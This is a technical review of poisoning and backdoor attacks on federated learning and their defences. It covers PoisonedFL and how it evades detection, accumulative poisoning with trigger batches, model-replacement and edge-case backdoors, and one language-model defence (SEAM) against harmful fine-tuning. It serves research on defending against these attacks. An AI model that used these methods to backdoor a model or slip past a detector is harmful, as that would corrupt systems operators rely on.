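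The most useful test of consistency would draw new signs every round and keep everything else the same. The published ablations don't include this test, but the norm clipping results come fairly close, because clipping cuts all oversized updates to the same length. With the default numbers, 24 malicious clients among 144 can shift the average by up to M/6 in each round, where M is the clipping threshold. Over 10,000 rounds, shifts in a fixed direction add up to about 1,667M before honest clients respond. If the fake clients jointly picked a new random direction each round, the typical total would be about 17M. On CIFAR-10 with clipping, the attack that used fresh random vectors had no effect (34.7% error, compared with 35.0% for no attack), while PoisonedFL reduced the model to guessing. This is good evidence that consistency matters, though the random attack's clients may also have disagreed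 with one another within each round, which would weaken that attack further.

### Detecting a direction that never changes

Xie and colleagues built a defence against their own attack by looking for clients whose update signs never change. For each client, the server counts how many signs change between successive updates and averages the count over recent rounds. It then sorts the clients into two groups, treats the group with fewer changes as fake, removes it and retrains with the remaining clients. Fake clients in standard PoisonedFL have a count of exactly zero, and the defence identified them accurately.

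To evade detection, each fake client reversed the signs of a small random share of its update values every round, changing the corresponding parameters only slightly. Once that share exceeded about 8%, detection accuracy fell to zero, and the attack still ruined the model under the median, the trimmed mean and norm clipping.

This result also shows that the flipping rate is an imperfect measure of cancellation. Reversing a random 8% of the signs each round makes about 15% of them differ between one update and the next (2 × 0.08 × 0.92). In the earlier calculation, where each flip started from the previous round's sign, a 15% rate would leave a net displacement of only about 76 pushes out of 1,000. Here the net displacement is about 920, because the signs always return to the same s and the reversed pushes are tiny. A server that measures how many of a client's signs change between rounds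 cannot distinguish these cases, but one that adds up each client's updates over a long period could.

A 15% rate was, somewhat surprisingly, enough to escape detection. If honest clients' signs were close to random, their rate would be near 50% and the fake clients would still stand out. Honest clients in this test probably changed far fewer signs than that, or varied so much that the sorting failed. The server also labels no clients as fake when the two groups overlap too much.

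A second defence looked for clients whose updates were too similar within each round, since all of PoisonedFL's fake clients send the same update. It worked until the attacker added enough random noise to make the fake clients' updates differ. The noise had to be slightly larger in magnitude than the update, but it largely averages out over clients and rounds, leaving the signs that the updates share. In a third defence, the server scaled the model's total change down to a preset magnitude at the end of training. The error on Purchase fell but remained high, because most of the change was still in the attacker's direction.

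In these tests the attacker always chose its attack after the defence was set, and knew which defence to evade. A server that combined both detection methods, or switched between methods during training, would be harder to evade. FLDetector, an existing defence that looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, did worse than either method because the fake clients' updates were consistent, so it classified them all as honest.

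### A retest with very different results

In a 2026 paper, Mouri and colleagues compared their own attack, XFED, with other attacks, including PoisonedFL. On MNIST with plain averaging, PoisonedFL reduced accuracy by 83.6 percentage points, close to the original result. Against each of nine robust rules and defences, the reduction was between 3.4 and 14.0 points. The next table compares the two studies' results for the methods they share, as losses of accuracy in percentage points.

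| Rule | MNIST: Xie | MNIST: Mouri | Purchase: Xie | Purchase: Mouri | CIFAR-10: Xie | CIFAR-10: Mouri |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 88 | 84 | 91 | 72 | 56 | 62 |
| Median | 82 | 8 | 54 | 36 | 56 | 38 |
| Trimmed mean | 87 | 14 | 46 | 43 | 55 | 51 |
| Multi-Krum | 73 | 5 | 63 | 5 | 55 | 3 |
| FLTrust | 85 | 7 | 46 | 3 | 54 | 6 |
| FLAME | 86 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 43 | 9 |

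The studies disagree less on Purchase and CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. On those two datasets, their results for the trimmed mean almost agree, and both find large losses for the median. MNIST may be a poor dataset for testing defences. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), a survey of 50 papers on defences, calls it intrinsically robust and warns that it can make a defence look better than it is. About 30% of the papers surveyed used only MNIST.

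For Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME, which reject or reweight whole updates, the conflict extends to all three datasets, though the gap is modest for FLAME on Purchase. The pattern resembles the ablation in which the attacker always sent enormous updates, which worked against the median and trimmed mean but not against Multi-Krum. In the retest, the fixed direction may have worked while the adjustment of magnitudes did not. Mouri and colleagues say that PoisonedFL is "highly sensitive to parameter choices", which would fit this explanation, but it remains a guess because they varied only their own attack's parameters.

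### Possible reasons for the difference

The two MNIST experiments differed in many ways at once.

| | Xie and colleagues | Mouri and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clients | 1,200 genuine, 240 fake | 100 |
| Clients per round | 144 | All |
| Rounds | 6,000 | 275 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 1 |
| Training examples per genuine client | 50 | 600 |
| Data split | Moderately uneven | Even |
| Network | Convolutional | Fully connected |

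Two of these differences, the data split and the participation rate, are unlikely to be responsible. Xie and colleagues varied the split on CIFAR-10 from perfectly even to highly uneven, and PoisonedFL reduced the model to near guessing every time, although an even split did help the defences against the older attacks. They also varied participation on FashionMNIST from 1% of clients per round to all of them, and the results barely changed. Both tests kept 1,200 genuine clients and the original training settings, so either difference could still matter in combination with, say, a small number of clients.

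Mouri and colleagues partly tested the effect of the number of clients by repeating the Purchase experiment with 10,000 clients, 100 of whom took part in each round. They kept the malicious share at 20% and the length at 500 rounds. PoisonedFL's effect rose from 4.7 points to 41.4 under Multi-Krum and from 43.0 to 62.2 under the trimmed mean, but stayed below 5 under FLTrust and FLAME. These results support their statement that PoisonedFL does better in systems with many devices, but only for some rules.

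Even there, the larger number of clients seems to have made the rules less effective against attacks in general. In the same comparison, MPAF's effect under Multi-Krum rose from 3.5 points to 45.2, and Min-Max's from 9.5 to 42.5. If the same data was divided among 100 times as many clients, each had about 16 examples instead of about 1,600. Updates from so few examples are very noisy, which would make any malicious update harder to recognise. Noise would have been a bigger problem in the original MNIST experiment, with 50 examples per client, than in the retest, with 600. Neither study separates the effect of the number of clients from the effect of how much data each one holds.

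A further run with 50,000 clients, 500 of them per round, suggests that scale alone does not explain why PoisonedFL did less damage than in the original study. The run used EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters much like FEMNIST. The attack lowered accuracy by 15 points with the median, 22 with the trimmed mean and 20 with Multi-Krum, and by less than 9 with each of six other defences. In the original study, it lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by 50 points with the trimmed mean and 70 with Multi-Krum.

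The original MNIST run had 22 times as many rounds as the retest, but the retest took much larger steps. In the one-parameter model, the approach to the final offset depends on the number of rounds multiplied by the learning rate, which is 275 in the retest and 60 in the original. By that measure, the malicious updates had more opportunity to accumulate in the retest, so too little accumulation would not explain the different results. The shorter run could still have hurt PoisonedFL by leaving it little time to adjust, because its feedback test looks back over 50 rounds and 275 rounds contain only five separate periods of that length. Neither study repeated the attack with a different number of rounds, so this too is a guess.

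PoisonedFL's effect also depends on the network, at least in the retest. Mouri and colleagues ran FashionMNIST with a small fully connected network and with AlexNet, a larger convolutional one. Switching from the small network to AlexNet raised the attack's effect from 12 points to 25 under the trimmed mean, but lowered it from 38 points to 4 under SignGuard, a defence that filters updates by their proportions of positive and negative values. Because these changes are large and go in opposite directions, it is risky to draw conclusions from any single cell of either study's tables.

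The results of those two FashionMNIST experiments also warrant caution because some figures were probably copied from one experiment to the other by mistake. For LIE, Min-Max and the Fang attack under four aggregation rules, 11 of the 12 reported losses are identical to two decimal places for the two networks, which independent training runs would almost never produce. The figures for PoisonedFL differ between the networks.

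Each research group was also promoting its own attack, and had more reason to tune that attack than its rivals. Independent comparisons appear to be scarce. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) cites PoisonedFL in arguing that defences need a memory of earlier rounds, which shows the attack's influence but doesn't establish how strong it is.

XFED suggests that an attack may not need a fixed direction. Each compromised device works alone, computes its honest update and pushes it backwards by an amount estimated from past changes in the global model. The devices share no sign vector, and their directions can change every round. On MNIST, XFED reduced accuracy under FLAME by 79 points, compared with 4 for PoisonedFL, although under the trimmed mean the two were about equal, at 15 and 14. XFED probably works without a fixed direction because honest updates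 computed at a damaged model tend to point back towards the undamaged one. Reversing them keeps pushing the model further away, so the malicious updates can accumulate, much as they do in inner-product manipulation.

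## Preparing a model so that one later step breaks it

PoisonedFL and XFED lower the model's accuracy as they run, so an operator who tracks accuracy has a chance to step in before the damage is complete. Accumulative poisoning gives much less warning. Pang and colleagues split the attack into a preparatory phase and a single later training step. The preparatory phase makes the model more sensitive to that step while hardly changing its accuracy. The later step then ruins the model by training it on one batch, called the trigger batch.

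### Why one step can do so much damage

Suppose the operator takes a training step on a batch S with learning rate β. Let g_S be the gradient of the loss on this batch and g_val the gradient of the loss on a set of validation examples, which stand in for inputs in general. The step moves the parameters by −βg_S, so to a first approximation

new validation loss = old validation loss − β(g_val · g_S).

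The error in this approximation is of order β². In ordinary training, the batch resembles the validation examples, so the two gradients point in broadly similar directions and their inner product is positive. The attacker wants it to be negative, as in inner-product manipulation, and here also large in magnitude.

Suppose β = 0.1, both gradients have length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5. Their inner product is then 2, and the step lowers the loss by 0.2. If the cosine were −0.5, the step would raise the loss by 0.2. If both gradients also had length 10, it would raise the loss by 5, which is more than twice the loss of a model that guesses among ten classes (about 2.3).

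An attacker who poisons only the final batch can change g_S but has no influence over the model that receives it. Pang and colleagues' attacker also changes the model, and with it both gradients. In each preparatory round t, the attacker tries to make the update's gradient line up with

g_t + λ∇(g_val · g_trig),

where g_t is the clean gradient for that round and g_trig is the gradient on the trigger batch. Training moves the model against this combined gradient. The first term therefore keeps the ordinary loss low, while the second makes the inner product a little smaller each time. The weight λ sets the balance between them. In their online experiments, Pang and colleagues enforced the tolerance γ on the validation loss by ending the preparation if accuracy fell below a set level, such as 80%.

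The second term is the gradient of a product of gradients, so it depends on the curvature of the loss. The attacker uses it to change how steep the loss is around the model's current parameters while keeping the loss itself about the same. By the end, the model still has a low loss, but a small change to its parameters in the wrong direction would raise it sharply.

For very large drops, the first-order formula is only a rough approximation. A step along a sharply curved direction can overshoot the lowest point even if both gradients agree. In the one-parameter model, a step changes the offset from x to (1 − βμ)x, which is farther from zero than x when βμ exceeds 2. The accuracy figures don't show whether overshooting or opposed gradients caused the drops, but both probably contribute.

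### The difference from a backdoor

In accumulative poisoning, the trigger is a batch of training data, whereas a backdoor's trigger is a pattern in an input that the attacker uses after training. An accumulative attack therefore requires no influence over the inputs that users submit, and after the trigger step the model fails on inputs in general.

A backdoor attacker raises the loss on inputs that carry the trigger, while Pang and colleagues' attacker changes the direction in which training on the trigger batch would move the model. This can leave the model's predictions on that batch correct, so a scan for inputs with strange predictions would probably find nothing wrong with a prepared model.

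### The collapse on CIFAR-10

Pang and colleagues first trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on clean CIFAR-10 data for 20,000 steps, reaching 83.38% accuracy. They then simulated federated learning with a server that clipped the combined gradient to length 10. One directly poisoned step lowered accuracy to 72.07%. In the other run, 1,000 preparatory steps left accuracy at 82.09%. A single step on a clean batch then lowered it to 27.66%, so a filter that inspected only that batch would not have detected the attack.

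The damage depends on how long the attacker prepares and on whether the trigger batch is itself poisoned:

| Preparatory steps | Accuracy after a clean trigger batch | Accuracy after a poisoned trigger batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 84.12% | 68.68% |
| 200 | 63.02% | 34.36% |
| 500 | 41.71% | 15.59% |

After 50 steps, a clean batch did no harm. A poisoned batch did more damage after 200 steps than a clean batch did after 500.

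Reloading the most recent backup after the collapse restores normal accuracy, but that backup is already prepared, so the same batch would break it again. The operator has to go back to a copy from before the preparation began, and the accuracy record gives little indication of when that was.

### Gradient clipping

The next table shows accuracy after the trigger step for different limits on the length of the combined gradient. For the direct attack, the table gives the lowest accuracy among the four attack strengths that Pang and colleagues tried. The prepared models had 1,000 preparatory steps, followed by a clean trigger batch.

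| Attack | No limit | Limit 10 | Limit 1 | Limit 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 10.18% | 70.16% | 83.14% | 83.66% |
| Prepared, λ = 0.02 | 21.73% | 27.66% | 69.54% | 80.98% |
| Prepared, λ = 0.08 | 11.17% | 21.17% | 61.87% | 76.55% |

If the server doesn't limit gradient size, an attacker can reduce the model to guessing in one step by sending a huge gradient, without any preparation. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls the accumulative attack "significantly more destructive than traditional poisoning attacks", but in these tests that is true only when the server clips gradients. Preparation helps in that case because a much shorter step can break a prepared model.

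Longer clean training did not protect the model. After 100 passes through the data instead of 40, and with each gradient component limited to 10, direct poisoning left accuracy at 84.45% and the prepared attack lowered it to 25.45%. On MNIST, limiting each component to 0.1 kept accuracy above 98% under direct poisoning, but accuracy still fell to 51.28% when the model had first gone through 200 preparatory steps.

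Tight clipping slows down training, as Pang and colleagues' training curves show, but the slowdown is easy to miss in a benchmark. In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 model with 86.3% accuracy on 100 more clean batches. It ended at 86.2% with clipping and 84.4% without. Clipping looks beneficial here because the new data resembled the old and the model had little left to learn. With tight clipping, a service whose data keeps changing would adapt more slowly, much like the anomaly detector that never discards old data.

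In these experiments, the server clipped only the combined gradient, so a single malicious client among 100 could choose the result, up to the clipping limit, much as it could under plain averaging. Norm clipping prevents this by clipping each client's update before combining them. Pang and colleagues got their most dramatic results with the weaker form of clipping.

### Smaller drops from altered images

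In the online experiments, the attacker altered training images but could not write gradients directly. Each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by at most ε. The table gives the accuracy lost in the trigger step alone, in percentage points.

| Limit ε | Poisoned trigger, no preparation | Poisoned trigger, basic preparation | Strongest variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 1.27 | 3.31 | 6.72 |
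| 16/255 | 2.53 | 3.54 | 11.09 |
| 0.1 | 2.86 | 6.91 | 11.99 |

These drops are far smaller than the 54 points in the federated experiment, presumably because slightly altered images can produce only a limited range of gradients. The preparation was also easier to notice, since it lowered accuracy from 83.38% to between 78.4% and 81.6% before the trigger step. Still, a clean batch lowered a prepared model's accuracy by 3.95 points, whereas it raised an unprepared model's by 0.69. Replacing the network's batch normalisation, which rescales its internal signals using statistics from each batch, gave similar results.

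Some of the larger drops required changing the optimiser's momentum factor, which a data supplier could not do. Momentum adds a running sum of past gradients to each new one. With the normal factor of 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago has about a third of its original weight. In some runs, Pang and colleagues raised the factor to 1.1 during the preparation, which gives the same gradient 2.6 times its original weight. This doubled the drop from a clean trigger batch, from about 4 points to 8, but increased the drop from the strongest attack only from 11.04 points to 11.99.

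### What the attacker has to know and control

The attacker in these experiments could see the model's parameters throughout, and in the federated case also knew the random seeds. The attacker also needs to know the trigger batch in advance, because every preparatory update targets that batch. This is easy for an attacker who supplies the batch but hard for one waiting for a particular batch of honest data.

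An attacker may not need an exact copy of the current model. Zhu and colleagues crafted poisoned examples on older copies and used them against a model with their defence. The trigger step then caused a drop of between 2.8 and 3.5 points, compared with 3.8 when the attacker used the current model.

The attacker also altered every example in every preparatory batch by default. Pang and colleagues calculate that this amounts to only 4.76% of all the data the model saw, because 40 clean passes came first, but the attacker still has to control the whole stream while the attack lasts. When the attacker altered only 10% of each batch, the drop caused by a fixed poisoned trigger shrank from 6.67 points to 2.15, about the same as without preparation. When the attacker kept improving the trigger during the preparation, the same limit reduced the drop from 12.03 points to 6.23, so partial control can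 still help the attacker.

### Opposed gradients in a language model

These experiments all used small image classifiers, but a defence for language models shows that the underlying idea works at a larger scale. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, a method meant to stop people from removing a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. SEAM trains the model so that the gradient on harmful data points away from the gradient on ordinary data. Fine-tuning the model on harmful data then also makes it worse at other tasks.

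They tested it mainly on Llama-2 7B. Before any tampering, the protected model averaged 50.8% on four standard tests, compared with 51.6% for the original, and it could still learn harmless tasks normally. After 250 steps on harmful data at the highest learning rate they tried, its average fell below 30%. When they left out the term that opposes the gradients, harmful fine-tuning hardly affected these scores. This is more direct evidence for the mechanism than Pang and colleagues' accuracy figures. However, the developer controlled the training completely and the collapse took many steps, so these results don't show whether an outsider could prepare a large model through small poisoned updates.

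### Comparing the model with an older copy

Zhu and colleagues look for poisoned examples by running each incoming example through both the current model and an older copy. The attacker tunes the poisoned examples to the current model, so they should disturb its output more than the older copy's. The defence measures how much the two models' class probabilities differ, which Zhu and colleagues call memorization discrepancy. The measure is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

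The age of the old copy makes a large difference. With a ResNet and a copy from four epochs earlier (an epoch is one pass through the data), the average discrepancy was 0.43 for clean examples and 0.73 for poisoned ones. With a copy from 28 epochs earlier, the averages were 0.73 and 4.02. But with VGG-11, another image network, poisoned examples scored lower than clean ones at five of the six intervals up to 24 epochs, so an operator who picked any of those five would flag the wrong examples.

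When an example's score exceeds a threshold, the defence alters the example in small steps that reduce the model's loss on it, and stops once the score is low enough. The threshold rises with every batch because the scores of clean examples rise too. Zhu and colleagues compared this selective correction with clipping and with adversarial training, which here means correcting every example. The CIFAR-10 model started at 86.3%.

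| Defence | After 100 clean batches | Under attack, before trigger | After trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.4% | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2% | 79.7% | 75.1% |
| Correcting every example | 77.2% | 80.1% | 75.3% |
| Selective correction | 84.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |

Selective correction did best under attack and avoided most of the harm that indiscriminate correction does to clean training. But it beat clipping by only about two points, and each batch took 13 times as long.

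The attack in this test was also quick and poorly hidden. The undefended model received one preparatory batch and lost more than ten points before the trigger step. The defended models received three batches. These results are therefore weak evidence about a quiet preparation of 1,000 steps. A small federated trial did run for 500 preparatory steps, and its final accuracy was 69.23% without a defence, 78.95% with clipping and 79.84% with clipping guided by the discrepancy.

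The threshold needs careful tuning. With the setting used for the main CIFAR-10 test, 28% of clean examples also qualified for correction. Replacing the old copy from epoch 20 with one from epoch 30 lowered the final accuracy to 63.6%, and readjusting the threshold brought it back to 76.8%.

An attacker who knows about the measure can try to keep the discrepancy low, but this weakens the attack. As Zhu and colleagues tightened the limit on the discrepancy, the drop from the trigger step shrank from 30.04 points to 5.43. They tested this attack on an undefended model, so the figures show how much evasion weakens the attack but not whether it gets past the defence. A drop of 5.43 points is still larger than the 3.8 points the ordinary attack achieved against their defence, so evasion could be worthwhile. No one seems to have tested the method independently since.

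### Steering accuracy to a chosen level

In Pang and colleagues' attack, the attacker keeps accuracy above a floor to hide the attack, then stops doing so at the end. In *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead present FedSA, an attack that aims for a particular accuracy. It is meant to leave the global model somewhat less accurate than it should be, for example by 10%, which they suggest could harm a commercial competitor.

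The attacker first obtains a reference model with the desired accuracy, for instance by stopping training early, and then steers the global model towards it. The attacker designs the malicious updates to make the difference between the two models decay exponentially. An extra push of fixed strength corrects the global model whenever honest updates move it off the planned path. Engineers call this technique sliding mode control.

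Pan and colleagues prove that the model reaches the target, but the proof assumes that the malicious updates have a usable effect on the combined model. When a rule such as Krum discards those updates, small changes to them don't affect the combined model, so the attacker can't use them to steer it.

The attack often brought the model's accuracy close to the attacker's target. With five malicious clients among 50 and a target of 50% on CIFAR-10, the model ended at 50.9% under plain averaging, 51.0% under the median and 50.5% under Multi-Krum. Without an attack, it reached between 64% and 67%. On MNIST with the median, however, the attacker aimed for 80% and the model ended at 69.7%.

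The damage is harder to notice when the attacker's target accuracy is closer to normal, especially if the model has no undamaged history for comparison. With a target of 60%, FedSA left the model at 59.8% accuracy under plain averaging.

### Explanations that change while accuracy holds

Accuracy is a coarse measure of a model's condition, as Hu and Duan also note, and some attacks are designed not to affect it. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2025) attack the heat maps that people use to check which regions of an image most influenced a classifier's prediction. Grad-CAM is a common method for producing these maps.

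The malicious clients change the colours of their own training images but not the labels. For each image, they pick the colour change that alters the heat map most without altering the prediction. They then train normally and send the resulting update. Over many rounds, the global model's heat maps for clean images change as well.

Riya and colleagues measured how similar the attacked models' heat maps were to those of an unattacked model, on a scale where 1 means identical. On photographs of fires, with 10% of clients malicious, similarity fell from 0.785 after 20 rounds to 0.620 after 50. On CIFAR-10, with half the clients malicious, only 35.5% of the most highlighted pixels still matched after 50 rounds. The attacked CIFAR-10 model agreed with the reference predictions 98.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% for a run with no malicious clients. These percentages measure agreement rather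 than accuracy, which was only 70.2% for the unattacked CIFAR-10 model.

The reported figures suggest that the change in the heat maps levels off as the number of rounds and the share of malicious clients increase, although the paper describes it as roughly proportional to both. On CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients, the loss of similarity grew from 0.288 at round 20 to 0.405 at round 50, a factor of 1.4 for 2.5 times as many rounds. At round 20, tripling the malicious share raised the loss of similarity by a factor of about 1.5.

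A more serious problem is the lack of a baseline. The similarity for unattacked models is 1.000 in every case, which suggests that Riya and colleagues compared each model with itself. Two honest training runs would also produce somewhat different heat maps, and without knowing how different, we cannot tell how much of the change the attack caused. The change increases with the malicious share, which is better evidence that the attack has an effect.

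Robust aggregation helped only partly, raising the share of matching highlighted pixels from 41.3% under plain averaging to between 57.7% and 59.0% under the trimmed mean, the median and FLTrust. Riya and colleagues suggest that operators keep a fixed set of images and check whether the model's heat maps for them change from round to round. Honest training also changes heat maps, so an operator would first have to learn how much change is normal.

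## How constrained attacks compare with unconstrained ones

The attacks in the last three sections all stay within some limit so that the server keeps using their updates or the operator notices nothing. An attacker could instead ignore every limit and try to do all the damage in one round. This works immediately if the server averages whatever it receives. If the server discards unusual updates, the unconstrained attack achieves nothing, while a constrained one keeps contributing a little in each round.

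### What a limit costs the attacker

Suppose 2% of clients are malicious and the server clips every update to length 1 before averaging. Together, the malicious clients can move the average by at most 0.02 per round. Moving the model a distance of 5 would take them at least 250 rounds, even if all their updates pointed in the same direction. Without clipping, they could cover that distance in one round by sending updates of length 250.

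Honest clients slow the attack further. If their training undoes 0.2% of the accumulated displacement each round, the attacker needs 347 rounds, and at 0.3% it needs 462. At 0.4% the displacement approaches 5 but never reaches it, and at 1% it levels off at 2.

The PoisonedFL tests showed that clipping scales down an oversized update but still uses it, while a filter such as Multi-Krum rejects it. Under clipping, staying within the size limit therefore helps the attacker only if it improves the update's direction.

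### Replacing the model in one round

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, by Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, introduced model replacement, the best-known unconstrained attack. The attacker trains a model X that does the main task well and also contains the backdoor, then sends an update large enough to replace the global model with X. If the server divides each update by 100 before adding it to the global model G, the attacker sends 100(X − G). To get exactly X, the attacker would also have to subtract the other clients' updates, as in the earlier example with ten clients. Those updates mostly cancel out near the end of training, so the attack works best on a model that has almost converged.

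Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten per round, and on next-word prediction with about 83,000 Reddit users, 100 per round. The image backdoors made the model label certain cars, such as green cars or cars with racing stripes, as birds. The text backdoors made it complete a given sentence with a chosen word. A single malicious update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the success rate then declined gradually. A data poisoning attacker, who trained on the same kind of backdoor examples but didn't enlarge the update, had no effect in one round.

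When the attacker could take part repeatedly, one malicious participant in 100 using model replacement did as well on CIFAR-10 as 20 using data poisoning. For word prediction, model replacement reached a mean success rate of 50% with 0.01% of participants (about eight). To match this, data poisoning would need 400 participants according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% (about 2,000) according to its results section, so model replacement needed either 50 or 250 times fewer.

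In the image tests, only the attacker had training pictures with the backdoor feature. Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected the model to forget the backdoor faster if honest participants had similar pictures. Later experiments suggest that whether honest participants have such pictures matters a great deal.

### Training within a limit

Model replacement produces very long updates, which a server could easily spot if it can inspect them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore proposed constrain-and-scale, which adds a penalty to the attacker's training loss:

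α × (ordinary and backdoor loss) + (1 − α) × (how unusual the model looks to the server).

The attacker then enlarges the resulting update as before, though usually by less. They compared this with a simpler method, train-and-scale, in which the attacker trains freely and then scales the update to the maximum length the server accepts. Training freely worked better when the server checked only the update's length. They suggest that free training makes the largest changes to the weights that matter most for the backdoor. Adding the penalty during training worked better when the server also used cosine similarity to check the model's direction. So the attacker benefits from training under a constraint only when rescaling afterwards wouldn't satisfy it.

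Other tests combined clipping with noise, with 1,000 participants per round. The attack still worked if at least 5% of the participants were malicious. But with a clipping limit of 15, five of the ten backdoor sentences would have required longer updates than the limit allowed. Tighter clipping and more noise stopped the attack but greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. These tests measured success after a single round of attack, so the figures leave out anything further rounds could have added.

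In 2019 Sun and colleagues studied repeated attacks under a limit on the length of each update and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s by 30 chosen writers as 1s. Unlike in the earlier work, honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s by the same writers. The unconstrained attacker trained freely and enlarged its update to replace the global model. The norm-bounded attacker alternated between training its model and moving it back to within a small distance of the global model, so that the enlarged update would not exceed the limit.

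Even without a defence, the unconstrained attack weakened once fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. With one attacker in every round, limiting the norm of each update to 3 stopped the norm-bounded attack and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little noise helped. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2, so even the limit of 3 was well above the size of most honest updates.

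With 30 equally weighted clients, an attacker can move the average by 0.1 per round under a limit of 3 and by about 0.17 under a limit of 5. If these pushes simply added up, the tighter limit would only delay the attack. A sharp difference in results between the two limits makes more sense if honest clients repair a share of the damage in every round, so that the backdoor settles at a strength proportional to the push. The one-parameter model behaves this way, although Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

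### Rare inputs and a smaller ball

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) argued in *Attack of the Tails* that an attacker can get past clipping by choosing inputs that honest clients rarely have. Honest training then does little to correct the model's response to those inputs. One of these "edge-case backdoors" made a CIFAR-10 model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and another made a digit classifier read 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s.

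They compared three attackers:

- A data-only attacker mixes the backdoor examples into its training data and runs the normal software.
- A projected attacker changes the training procedure so that its model stays within a small ball around the global model.
- A projected attacker with replacement uses an even smaller ball and then enlarges the update.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 200 clients, with ten taking part in each round and an attack every ten rounds. The server's defence was clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, a geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) or a small amount of added noise. Both projected attacks could get past every defence once Wang and colleagues had tuned the radius of the ball. A radius of 2 was small enough to get past clipping, which had a threshold of 2, but too large to get past Krum, Multi-Krum or the geometric median. The projected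 attack was stronger against Krum than against no defence, because Krum sometimes selected the malicious update and ignored all the honest ones.

The data-only attack failed against Krum and Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 because training on the unusual examples produced large updates. Clipping and the geometric median slowed the attack but did not stop it. Wang and colleagues suggest that it inserted part of the backdoor each time the attacker took part. They also varied how often the attacker took part, from every round to one round in a hundred, and found that less frequent attacks took longer but still succeeded if training continued long enough.

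These findings seem to contradict Sun and colleagues', most clearly in the digit experiments. Both experiments had 3,383 clients and drew 30 per round. Wang and colleagues' server clipped updates more tightly, to a length of 2, and their attacker took part in only one round in ten, yet the backdoor survived. The honest clients' data most likely explains the difference. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients half of the rare examples with correct labels, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong. It weakened further when honest clients held 90% of them. Whether small malicious updates accumulate therefore depends at least as much on how well honest data covers the attacker's target as on the length limit.

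Filters that stop these attacks also exclude honest clients. In one test, Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected those clients' updates. Multi-Krum selected one of their updates only when several of these clients took part in the same round.

### When the attacker can only change data

A data poisoning attacker has to produce every update from a dataset, and how much this restricts the attacker depends on the model. In linear regression, the gradient on one example is the prediction error multiplied by the input, so an attacker who can choose any input and label can produce any gradient. In an image classifier, pixels have a fixed range and labels come from a short list, so a dataset can produce only some gradients.

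In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove that an attacker who can only supply data can bring a shared model as close as they like to any target that an attacker sending arbitrary gradients can reach, and that the reverse also holds. The result applies to one broad class of systems, in which each user has a personal model as well as the shared one, and a penalty discourages the two from drifting apart.

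The proof replaces the gradient attack with a poisoned dataset in two steps. First, if the attacker's gradients converge to a fixed value, some fixed personal model would have the same effect. Second, the attacker labels random inputs with that model's outputs, and with enough of this data, the normal software learns the model.

A small example shows why this is hard to prevent. Suppose there are ten users with one parameter each. Nine are honest and have so much data that their personal models stay at 0, and the tenth is the attacker. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance between a personal model and the shared one, the shared model settles at the average of all ten personal models. To move the shared model to 1, the attacker needs a personal model at 10, so it supplies enough data that fits a model at 10. The attacker has followed the protocol, and it can even show the server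 its dataset and claim that the data reflects its honest preferences.

If the penalty is proportional to the distance, the pull of each personal model is limited, however far away it is. In the example, the shared model then stays at 0. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that a smooth version of this penalty prevented an attacker from steering the model to any point it chose. The penalty works much like clipping, except that the limit is built into the loss.

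The equivalence requires convex losses, which rules out neural networks, and a constant learning rate. Users must also be able to recover their preferred models by supplying enough data. The theorem doesn't limit how much data the attacker may need. It covers only attacks whose gradients converge and concerns only the final model, so it excludes attacks that depend on timing, such as a prepared model and its trigger batch. Data poisoning might also take much longer to reach the same target.

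### When the gap closes for the best defence

A second result concerns the error that remains under the best possible defence. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, ask whether an operator wastes effort by preparing for arbitrary updates if real attackers can only change data. Let f of n clients be malicious. Let ζ² measure how much honest clients' gradients differ from their average, and let μ measure how steeply the loss rises away from its lowest point. They prove that, with data poisoning alone, every first-order training method can be left with an error of order

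(f/n) × ζ²/μ.

They also prove that a server using the trimmed mean achieves an error of the same order against arbitrary updates if clients send running averages of their gradients. So for these problems, an operator who assumes a weaker attacker cannot lower the worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

The lower bound holds because poisoned data can be identical to data from honest clients that differ from the rest. Suppose 90 of 100 clients have data that fits a parameter of 0 and the other 10 have data that fits 10. If all the clients are honest, the best shared value is their average, 1. If the 10 are malicious, the best value is 0. The server can't distinguish these cases, so its answer must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. The attacker would gain nothing here by sending arbitrary vectors. If honest clients all have the same data, ζ is zero and this error disappears.

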